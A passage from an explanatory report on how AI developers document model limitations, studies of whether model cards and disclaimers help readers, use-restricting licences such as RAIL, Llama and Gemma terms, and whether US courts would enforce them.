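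Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, looked at fewer models but read the documents themselves. They chose 132 models, favouring popular models, company models and projects that had adopted the model card format. Only 32% of the documents explained when not to use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% backed that discussion with a measurement. Mehraj and colleagues also found explicit limitations in only a minority of the prominent model cards they surveyed.

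Bhat and colleagues gave credit for covering a topic, however thinly. One card described its model as a Dutch language model but did not state whether it suited news, reviews or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people and bags in images, gave details that a security camera installer could act on. It stated that results are worse when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, or when the light is poor. Few of the documents were this specific, so the share that would help someone make a decision is probably well below 32%.

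### Testing, competition and candour

Chakraborti and colleagues studied 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. The odds that a model's risks were documented were about 2.5 times as high if it had a published evaluation, after adjusting for differences such as model and team size. For example, if 5% of models without a published evaluation had a risk section, about 12% of similar models with a published evaluation would have one.

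A conscientious developer may both test a model and disclose its risks, so this doesn't show that testing makes developers candid. Developers who also reported their model's carbon emissions were much more likely to document risks, which suggests that conscientiousness explains at least part of the pattern.

Competition seems to discourage developers from documenting risks. Hugging Face ran a leaderboard that ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks, and 789 of the models in the study had entered it. Each standard deviation increase in a model's score was associated with 53% lower odds that its developer documented risks, which would reduce a 9% chance to about 4%. Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely than other developers to document risks. Developers of medical and financial models were no more likely to do so than the rest, although their users have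 more to lose.

### What the large companies disclose

Most people use models from a few large companies, whose documentation is much longer than a typical card on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The companies earned 40% of the available points for disclosure about their models' capabilities and 32% for disclosure about risks, a category that includes limitations.

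| What the company made public | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk tests from before the release, published with the model | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
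| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Most of these companies disclosed which dangers they had considered, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that their safeguards reduced those dangers, and only IBM let outsiders repeat its risk tests.

Developers' scores for risks varied widely. IBM earned every point, while Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Meta and DeepSeek, which along with Alibaba are among the most influential developers of open-weight models, earned 20% each. Omissions by these three matter more than those by a developer that hosts its model, because a warning in the documentation is one of the few safeguards they can release with the weights.

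The average score over all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because 55 of the questions were new. The team also made several existing questions stricter, to stop companies from earning points for useless disclosures, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the drop did come from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores cover models that the companies had chosen or released as their flagships by about May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are becoming dated.

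### Prompting developers to write more

If developers leave out limitations because they forget or don't know what to write, a reminder might help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before the card is exported.

They tested the tool on 16 people with experience of such work, half of whom used it. Everyone received a poor model card, chose between two models, built a third and updated the documentation. Three of the eight tool users added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race, while nobody in the other group did.

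This result is encouraging but weak. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the tool group one time in ten. One of the three also had a technical problem and couldn't open the tool until the end of the second task.

The tool did not visibly improve accuracy. Bhat and colleagues had planted three errors in the card, each contradicting the code. In the tool group, seven people corrected one error and one corrected two; in the other group, six corrected one and two corrected two. Nobody found all three. A fuller card can therefore still be wrong, and a reader can't easily tell.

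### Whether readers understand the cards

DocML's users were writing model cards, and research on people who read them is harder to find. Much of the field's effort has gone into designing formats. Winecoff and Bogen's review, for instance, covered far more proposed methods than empirical studies.

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people for *Interactive Model Cards*, who thought aloud as they explored different kinds of card. The first ten, experts in AI ethics, language processing and machine learning, looked at a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the card or know how to act on it. All ten also found the amount of text made it hard to skim, and six objected to the jargon. Three thought that even students of the subject struggled with terms such as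 "precision" and "recall".

These experts were predicting what other people would understand. Crisan and colleagues then showed a prototype to analysts without that training, and concluded that careful design and interactive features are important for orienting them. The prototype let users type in a sentence and see how the model handled it, or compare the model's performance on different groups of examples. One expert worried that this would make cards less standardised and more subjective. That would be acceptable if users found faults that the developer had missed, but they might also try only a few easy sentences and be reassured.

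The interviews did not test whether people would open the card on their own, because the researchers showed it to each participant and paid the experts $150 for an hour of their time. A software company with a deadline may never open it.

Adapted models are also harder to document. Crisan and colleagues met this difficulty when they prepared their materials, because their small sentiment model had been made by compressing a general language model and then fine-tuning the compressed copy for sentiment. They weren't sure how much of the earlier models' documentation belonged on the card, so they combined text from two cards. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open-weight model faces the same problem without their expertise. The model may still have a bias that is described on the original model's card, which the user has no reason to visit.

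### Adding cards to models that had none

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on Hugging Face. They picked 42 fairly popular models with no model card or a very short one. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and came to almost 600 words. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before its card was added and the three weeks after.

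Downloads also change for reasons unrelated to documentation, so Liang and colleagues followed 92 similar models that received no new card for comparison. In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the cards had no apparent effect. In the second batch, downloads rose 29% for models with new cards (95% interval: 11% to 48%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

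The team suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could explain the difference between the batches. At best, the experiment gives mixed evidence that a good card attracts users.

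Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a limitation statement works, because an effective statement should lead some readers to decide against using the model, which would lower the count. The new cards covered how to use the models as well as where they failed, so a card could attract some users and deter others. A download count can't separate these effects or show whether the remaining users used the model more carefully.

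More downloads could even increase total harm. If a card makes each use of a model 20% less harmful but increases use by 29%, total harm rises by about 3% (1.29 × 0.80 ≈ 1.03). Society might still be better off if the new users switched from a more harmful model, but knowing that would require measuring what they did before and after switching.

### Whether warnings change how far people rely on AI

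Most people who depend on a foundation model see no more than a line on the screen warning that the answer may be wrong. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested such warnings in a small experiment in which 52 people read short paragraphs of general information about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. They gave 378 sets of ratings, scoring each paragraph from 1 to 5 for trust, likely accuracy and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

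The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. The average rating was 3.40 for bold text, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for small print and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. People reported moderate influence even when there was no warning, which suggests that the question measured something else, perhaps a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. These ratings therefore don't show that warnings have no effect.

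Todkar also describes a "transparency paradox", in which a disclaimer makes an AI system seem honest and so increases trust in it. One participant wrote that the warning had made the AI seem aware of its limits. The effect could be real and serious, but Todkar's evidence for it is a few written comments. Todkar reports trust scores by subject and by whether the paragraph used persuasive phrases, but doesn't compare trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Most of the participants were men, many had master's degrees, and none had to act on what they read.

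To measure reliance properly, researchers would give people a task with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and count separately how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Separate counts matter because a warning can do harm by making people distrust correct answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. She is right 90% of the time if she always follows the model, but only 84% of the time if a general warning leads her to ignore a random fifth of its answers and use her own (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6).

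A specific warning can help a reader decide what to check. In the invented example of the hospital letters, a pharmacist short of time who rechecked only the letters naming ten or more drugs would see 24 of the 36 faulty lists. If she rechecked the same number of letters chosen at random, she would see nine on average. The difference is what a reader could gain from a stated error rate, but busy pharmacists may not use the rate this way.

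Of the steps from writing a limitation statement to reducing harm, there is strong evidence only about the writing, and most of that evidence shows omissions. The evidence on whether readers understand the statements comes from interviews, which suggest that standard cards suit specialists. None of these studies observed a downstream developer rejecting a model, narrowing a product or adding a check because of a card, and none measured harm.

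### Whom the statement serves

A sceptic could explain all this by arguing that limitation statements exist mainly to protect developers. Wan and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, whereas publishing risk results could bring lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. All 13 companies published their terms of use, but only three published tests of their safeguards. The disclaimers on popular Hugging Face models and the scarcity of measured failures also fit this explanation.

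If publishing a measured failure rate exposes a developer to lawsuits, developers who publish one give outsiders a claim to check as well as protecting themselves. An auditor can test the claim that a model gets 3% of dose lists wrong, but not the claim that it "may produce inaccurate output", because no result would contradict the second claim. A measured failure rate can also serve as evidence in court.

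There is some evidence that outside readers influence what developers do. Anthropic replaced the safeguard in Fable 5 after Willison and others objected. The Transparency Index has also had an effect, at least on what companies disclose. When Wan and colleagues sent the 13 companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 questions each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average. However, only seven companies agreed to prepare their own reports for the 2025 edition, down from 14 the year before, so companies can avoid some of this pressure by declining to take part.

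The sceptic seems right about general disclaimers but wrong about specific, measured limitations. Publishing specific limitations may help less through the customers they are written for than through critics, auditors and rivals who have the time and motive to read 300 pages. Those readers can achieve more when the model is hosted, as Fable 5 is, because the developer can still change it for every user.

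## Drafting licence terms that forbid harmful uses

A licence can forbid people to use a model where it fails, whereas a limitation statement only warns them. In an early example, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, turned a weather model's documented weakness into a licence clause. The model was trained on data from the northeastern United States and made very poor predictions for other places, so the clause forbade anyone to use it for forecasts elsewhere. Developers can also forbid things a model does well, such as writing convincing lies.

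### The parts of the licence

Software owners can permit others to copy and change their work, and can attach conditions to that permission. It is less certain that courts would uphold such conditions for model weights. A typical use-restricting licence has five parts, all present in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the company's Gemma open-weight models from before Gemma 4:

- The grant permits people to use, copy, modify and distribute the model.
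- The use restrictions list the forbidden purposes. Google keeps its list in a separate policy that the terms incorporate by reference.
- The pass-on clause obliges anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version, to include the same restrictions in their own agreements.
- The termination clause lets Google end the licence after a breach. The user must then delete every copy.
- The disclaimer supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and leaves the user to decide whether it is suitable.

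A licence's definitions determine how far its terms reach. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, defined distribution to include offering the model as a hosted service. A company that fine-tunes the model and sells access through an API therefore has to bind its customers to the restrictions, even though it never gives them the weights. BigScience also counted a model trained to imitate the original's output as a derivative, so the restrictions apply to that model too.

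Termination varies more. BigScience made its copyright grant "irrevocable" and included no general right to end the licence for misuse. BigCode, a later project that released the code-writing model StarCoder, dropped that word and made obeying the restrictions a condition of the grant. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues went much further, allowing the developer to disable the software, demand that copies be destroyed, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. (As drafted, the notice would announce a violation "by the Licensor", presumably a slip for the licensee.)

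Some of these powers have little effect once someone has downloaded the weights. BigCode's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode concedes in its FAQ that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. Remote restriction works only when people use the model through an API and the host can revoke their key. Developers of hosted models usually put the same kinds of prohibitions in their terms of service.

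BigCode also dropped the requirement in BigScience's licence to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. That requirement might have helped fixes reach copies that had already been downloaded.

The pass-on clause is the hardest part to write well. BigScience's licence requires redistributors to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision", but the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that it doesn't specify who may enforce them. Suppose a company adapts a BigScience model and one of its customers uses it to harass somebody. The victim, BigScience and the company might each have a right to sue the customer, or only the company might. It is also unclear whether the company must act on the harassment. Mitchell thinks a stronger licence would require redistributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations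 to the original developer, and would let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions themselves.

### From RAIL to Llama

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, were first proposed in 2018. Researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM produced the first two, one for end users and one for source code, according to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*. Few developers adopted them until 2022, when BigScience released BLOOM under a RAIL. BigScience based some of the licence's restrictions on the limitations stated in BLOOM's model cards.

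That August, BigScience published OpenRAIL-M, a general version for other people's models. The "M" stands for model, and "Open" means that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, as long as the use restrictions stay attached. The image generator Stable Diffusion used an adapted version. According to RAIL, the group behind the licences, this version left out two of BigScience's restrictions. One required people to disclose that content was machine-generated. The other, which most directly addressed fake images of real people, forbade impersonating people without their consent, such as through deepfakes. The adapted version kept the ban on harassment.

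Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) leaves the forbidden uses to a separate acceptable use policy, which is easier to revise from one release to the next. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* did not mention removing safeguards, whereas its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids intentionally circumventing them. The Llama 3.2 licence also protects Meta's commercial interests. For example, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission to use it.

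### Different clauses for the same harm

The three sets of terms in the table address many of the same harms, but the wording makes them cover different cases.

| Harm | BigScience | BigCode | Meta, for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Forbids giving medical advice and interpreting medical results | Forbids this only when intended as a substitute for professional care | Forbids practising medicine without a licence |
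| Impersonation | Forbids it without the person's consent | Forbids it for purposes of deception | Forbids it without consent or legal right, under a heading about intentional deception |
| Harassment | Forbids defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Forbids the same conduct if intentional | Forbids engaging in, promoting or facilitating it |
| Discrimination | Forbids uses that are intended to discriminate or have that effect | Forbids uses intended to discriminate | Forbids it in employment, credit, housing and other essential services |

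Suppose doctors at a clinic use a model to help explain blood test results, and check everything it writes. BigScience's terms appear to forbid this, while BigCode's allow it. Under Meta's terms, whether this is allowed depends on the law about who may practise medicine, so the same tool could be permitted in one country and forbidden in another.

BigScience's medical clause forbids a whole field of use. A ban on a field is fairly easy to apply, because it is usually clear whether a product gives medical advice, but it also blocks useful products. A ban on a kind of conduct, such as harassment, applies in every field and permits harmless uses, but someone has to judge each case. Meta combines the two by forbidding activities that risk death or injury, "including" military uses, which leaves it unclear whether an army could use Llama 4 to run its payroll.

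The requirement of intent matters most for discrimination. If a hiring tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men, and its maker never meant it to, the maker has probably broken BigScience's terms, which cover effects, but not BigCode's. An auditor can measure an effect, whereas proving intent may require internal emails or a confession. But a rule about effects can also catch a small company that used the model carefully and did not know anything was wrong.

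All three sets of terms forbid illegal uses. BigCode explains that it added other restrictions, which apply whatever the local law allows, because some countries have no laws against the harms on its list. But where criticising the government is a crime, the ban on illegal use means that a journalist who uses the model to write a critical article breaks the licence as well as the law.

### One clause in two drafts

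Contractor and colleagues give an extreme example of vague drafting, a software licence with the condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Hardly anyone thinks their own work is evil, so the condition rules out almost nothing in practice. Most vague clauses have the opposite problem and forbid too much. Take this invented ban on impersonation:

> You must not use the Model to impersonate anyone.

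A more precise draft might read:

> You must not use the Model to create text, sound or images that imitate a real, identifiable person without that person's consent, if you intend anyone to believe the imitation is genuine. You may create such imitations to test a model, a safeguard or people's ability to detect them, provided you show them only to people who have agreed to take part in the test.

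| Use | Vague draft | Precise draft |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a finance director's voice to order a payment | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A comedian imitates a politician in a sketch labelled as parody | Forbidden, read literally | Allowed |
| A safety researcher plays cloned voices to volunteers to see how often they are fooled | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A man posts a fake nude image of his former partner and labels it as fake | Unclear | Allowed |
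| A fraudster poses as an invented bank employee | Unclear | Allowed |

The precise draft handles the first three cases better but misses the last two. The fake nude humiliates its victim without deceiving anybody, and the invented bank employee isn't a real person. Broadening the clause to cover both would make it cover the comedian again. It is better to add a separate ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, whether or not they deceive anyone, and another on fraud. BigCode describes the same difficulty as a balance between restrictions that are too generic and ones so narrow that they miss harmful cases.

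The researcher may still breach other clauses. Testing an open-weight model properly often means trying to remove its safeguards, which Llama 4's policy forbids with no exception for research. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. An exception for testing therefore needs to apply to every restriction. BigScience advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to contact the licensor, but the licensor could refuse or not reply, and a researcher who has to ask first loses one of the main advantages of open weights.

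### How many developers adopted the restrictions

By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories (project folders on a hosting site) had adopted a responsible AI licence (RAIL), according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). On Hugging Face, RAILs grew from 1% of the repositories with a licence in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when they numbered 41,700. They ranked second by number of repositories, after the permissive Apache licence, and fourth by downloads.

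Image generators were the most common type of model under use-restricting licences, largely because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who published an adapted version of Stable Diffusion had to keep the restrictions, so much of the growth may have come from this pass-on clause. The figures therefore don't represent 41,700 separate decisions to restrict harmful uses.

The share then roughly halved in little more than a year. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable figure of 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, against 61.5% for open-source licences. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models (about 79,000) but not of the share.

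### Standard or tailored clauses

In the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but only some covered medical or military uses. In 2025 the researchers compared the wording by counting shared pairs of consecutive words. Most licences shared at least 10% of these pairs with another licence, and some were nearly identical.

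Clauses with similar wording can differ greatly in meaning. Five of the seven word pairs in BigScience's medical clause also appear in BigCode's, but only BigScience forbids helping a doctor to interpret results. Conversely, the harassment clauses of BigScience, Llama and Gemma share few words but forbid much the same conduct.

This variety is the main argument for standard clauses. Someone who combines two models under different licences may have to work out which rule is stricter on each point and obey it. Standard clauses also save small teams from writing their own. One of the four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and that the team lacked the resources for it. RAIL advises people to consult a legal expert before changing the restrictions in its sample licences.

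The case for tailoring a licence to its model is that different models can do different kinds of harm. The weather clause, for example, would be pointless in any standard licence. BigCode added a ban on generating malware because its model writes code, and a robotics developer told McDuff and colleagues that existing licences didn't address physical damage to people or property.

McDuff and colleagues propose a compromise called "standardized customization". Their online licence generator includes ten mandatory clauses and offers fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in about 14 months, and about half of them customised the list. The tool gives each clause fixed wording, so a lawyer who has studied a clause once can recognise it in another licence. The licences themselves can still vary, because fifteen independent options allow 32,768 combinations. Clause wording seems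 the right thing to standardise, along with the definitions and the pass-on clause, but 308 licences are too few to have had much effect on the field.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Several of the best-known developers have dropped use restrictions from their new open-weight models. Most have chosen Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence, standard open-source licences that permit any use. Google announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 in April (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same licence in August (Meta, *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026). Build Fast with AI's *Best Open Source AI Models August 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 under the MIT licence.

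| Developer | Earlier terms | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Earlier Gemma models: list of forbidden uses | Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4: list of forbidden uses | Muse Glimmer: Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3: list of forbidden uses | DeepSeek V4: MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: MIT with an attribution rule for large businesses | Kimi K3: own licence, with commercial conditions and a duty to obey the law |

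OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also use Apache 2.0, according to LLM Gateway's *9 Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026 (Compared)* (2026), and Yotta Labs (2026) lists GLM 5.2 under MIT. Restrictions are clearly becoming less common among the leading new models, but the older Llama and Gemma models keep theirs, and Stable Diffusion has returned to them after a period under an open-source licence.

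Some developers still write their own licence terms to protect revenue. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence requires a business that sells access to models to get a separate agreement for commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The licence does not list harmful uses.

Google said it made the change because developers need "autonomy, control, and clarity", without having to work through prescriptive terms of service. Competition probably mattered too. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Meta's release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A company lawyer already knows Apache 2.0 but has to review an unfamiliar list of forbidden uses. The remaining restrictions, such as those in Llama 4's terms, also prevent less harm now that a person put off by them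 can download Gemma 4 instead.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains a widely used definition of open source that bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour. A licence that forbids medical or military use does not meet this definition. The Llama 4 licence does not meet it either, and it also denies people and companies based in the EU rights over Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text). In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI accused Meta of "open washing", or taking credit for openness while withholding the freedoms that open source requires.

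When software can be used for any purpose, people can build on one another's work without asking whether the original developer would approve, and can combine software from many sources. Use restrictions interfere with this. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that nobody can add them to code received under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which forbids further restrictions. It is also unclear why a developer in one country should decide what is harmful for users everywhere.

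Defenders of the restrictions reply that freedom of use is one value among several, and that people harmed by a model never agreed to its release. BigCode argues that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm from it. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* calls open-source licences poorly suited to responsible use because they ignore what a particular model can do. Daniel McDuff, a co-chair of RAIL, said in VentureBeat's *New open license generator helps ensure responsible AI use* that older software usually had a narrower purpose, whereas people can easily use a foundation model for new ones.

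The OSI is right that these licences shouldn't be called open source, and BigCode says that its own licence doesn't meet the OSI's definition. That doesn't settle whether the restrictions are worth having. Contractor and colleagues presented them partly as a middle course for developers who would otherwise hold their models back. That argument has weakened now that Google and Meta, which used to insist on restrictions, release models without them. The remaining argument is that the restrictions prevent some harm, which Contractor and colleagues accept depends on enforcement. They warn that an unenforced licence could add to "ethics washing" by making a developer look responsible with little effort.

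## Whether courts would enforce a use restriction

A developer who sues over a forbidden use has to show that the user violated one of the developer's legal rights. The two main claims are copyright infringement and breach of contract. If the developer owns a copyright in the model, it can sue anyone who copies the model without permission, including people who never agreed to the licence. It can sue for breach only if the user accepted the licence as a contract.

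Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that both options are weak in American law. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over a harmful use that its terms forbade. Their conclusions are therefore predictions based on cases about other subjects, such as phone listings, song lyrics and social media posts.

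### Copyright in outputs and weights

American copyright protects original expression by human authors. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces from a prompt alone. It compared the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work needs a human author. A person who asks a chatbot for a poem therefore rarely owns a copyright in it, and the chatbot's developer has an even weaker claim. Most developers say they don't own the outputs.

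Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training software sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also doesn't cover processes or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But other people own most of that data, and running an automated filter over whatever is on the web involves little creative selection. The argument could also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work. The developer probably owns the software that runs the model, but users can switch to another program that reads the same weights.

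### The case for protecting weights

Courts have protected software that no human can read. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), an appeals court held that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, infringes copyright. Downloading weights also makes an exact copy. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because nobody writes them, whereas object code is a mechanical translation of instructions that a programmer wrote.

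Their reply is persuasive for a large model trained on billions of web pages. It is less persuasive for a small model that a team fine-tuned on a few thousand examples it wrote itself, because human choices shape the result more closely. Even that team would have to show that its expression is still present in the weights. Henderson and Lemley allow for such cases, saying only that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases".

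The best precedent for enforcing a free licence is Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen gave away software for controlling model trains, on conditions that included crediting its authors. A company used the code without meeting those conditions. The appeals court held that the terms were enforceable conditions of a copyright licence, so ignoring them could be infringement even though Jacobsen had charged nothing. The ruling helps a model developer only if it has a copyright to license.

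Breaking a ban on harmful uses might not infringe even a valid copyright. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit a copyright permission, and covenants, which are separate promises that only contract law can enforce. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about a games company's ban on bots, the appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. It found no such connection for the ban on bots. A ban on harassment looks more like that ban than like Jacobsen's terms, which governed copying and distribution. BigCode made compliance a condition of its licence, which helps but may not be enough to make a breach copyright infringement.

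### When a download makes a contract

To win a contract claim, the developer first has to show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must accept by clicking before going further. They are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are only available through a link on the site. "Sign-in wraps" fall between the two, with a notice near the button stating that continuing means accepting the terms.

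Developers can easily use clickwrap on their own download pages, as Meta does for Llama and Stability AI does for Stable Diffusion. Users can often download copies from other pages without agreeing to anything, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. A licence file that users can open but don't have to is closer to browsewrap.

Meta lost a similar argument about its social networks in Meta v. Bright Data (2024), where a court held that Meta's terms didn't stop a data company from collecting public posts without logging in.

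### When copyright law overrides the contract

Even if both parties agreed to a contract, US courts may not enforce it because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

Most courts apply this rule to uncopyrightable material too. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and companies could undo that choice if contracts let them control copying. A developer without a copyright in its weights may therefore also have trouble enforcing a contract that restricts copying them, because the contract looks like an attempt to recreate the missing right.

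Courts disagree about how broadly the rule applies. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), Zeidenberg bought a database of phone listings whose licence barred commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties and so isn't equivalent to a copyright. Many courts have followed that decision.

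The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite conclusion in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of breaking the site's terms by copying the transcriptions into search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the owners. The court held that copyright law overrode the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

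Under a third approach, courts ask whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the aims of copyright law, even if the contract creates no equivalent right. In X v. Bright Data (2024), Judge William Alsup used this approach to reject claims by the social network X against a company that collected and sold public posts. X didn't own its users' posts and had no right to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have prevented copying that the law permits as fair use, and restricted material, such as user names, that Congress left free for anyone to use. Alsup was a trial judge, so other courts need not follow his ruling.

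The same licence could therefore be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York. Many AI companies are based in California, and Henderson and Lemley think the federal appeals court there, the Ninth Circuit, may be moving away from ProCD.

### Restrictions on rivals and on harmful uses

Many developers also forbid people to use their models' outputs to train competing models. These terms are the most likely to fail. A developer who enforced one would be trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own, much as Genius did. Competition law is another obstacle, and judges may also consider that the developer trained its own model on other people's text.

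The table shows how four kinds of term might fare if the user had clearly agreed to them.

| Term | Court that follows ProCD | Court that follows Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train a rival model on the outputs | Might enforce it, unless it breaks competition law | Would probably refuse |
| Use the model only for non-commercial purposes | Would probably enforce it | Would probably refuse if the use consists of copying |
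| Pass the same terms on with every copy | Would probably enforce it against the person who agreed | Might well refuse |
| Do not impersonate real people to deceive | Would probably enforce it | Might enforce it |

Courts are more likely to enforce a ban on impersonation because it protects people from deception and doesn't mainly control copying. Judge Alsup accepted that copyright law leaves room for state privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should treat genuine restrictions on harm in a similar way. They expect narrow, specific terms to be more enforceable than vague ones.

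They don't separately assess pass-on clauses, which require users to impose the same bans on anyone they give the model to. Because these clauses govern copying and distribution, they are probably easier to override than the bans themselves. If so, a court might enforce the ban on impersonation against the first user but still let that user give the model away without the ban.

Developers have the least reason to sue over the terms that courts are most likely to enforce, such as a ban on harassment. If someone uses a free model to harass another person, the victim suffers most of the harm and the developer may have no measurable loss. By contrast, a developer may lose customers if a rival trains on its model's outputs.

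### Hacking, circumvention and trespass

Developers could try three other kinds of claim, but none offers much help against someone who misuses a model they obtained lawfully.

- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer that publishes its weights has put no lock on them, and the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting round a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, isn't the kind of circumvention the Act forbids.
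- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a system don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars think that tricking a model past its safeguards could still count as hacking. Henderson and Lemley consider that a stretch, especially when the developer has already handed over all the weights.
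- Trespass to chattels is interference with someone's physical property. California's highest court held in 2003 that a computer owner must show injury to the property itself or to its legal interest in it. X was later allowed to pursue a trespass claim after alleging that data collection had caused its servers to fail. Misusing downloaded weights doesn't touch the developer's servers.

Companies that host models have much stronger claims when somebody breaks in. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen access keys to make harmful images with its hosted AI service. The alleged theft gave Microsoft grounds to sue that didn't depend on its terms of use.

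### A model reposted without its licence

Suppose a developer releases the weights of an image generator. The licence forbids sexual images of real people without their consent and includes a pass-on clause. Beth clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model, and posts her version on another site without any terms. Carl downloads Beth's version, makes fake nude images of his colleague Dana, and posts them online.

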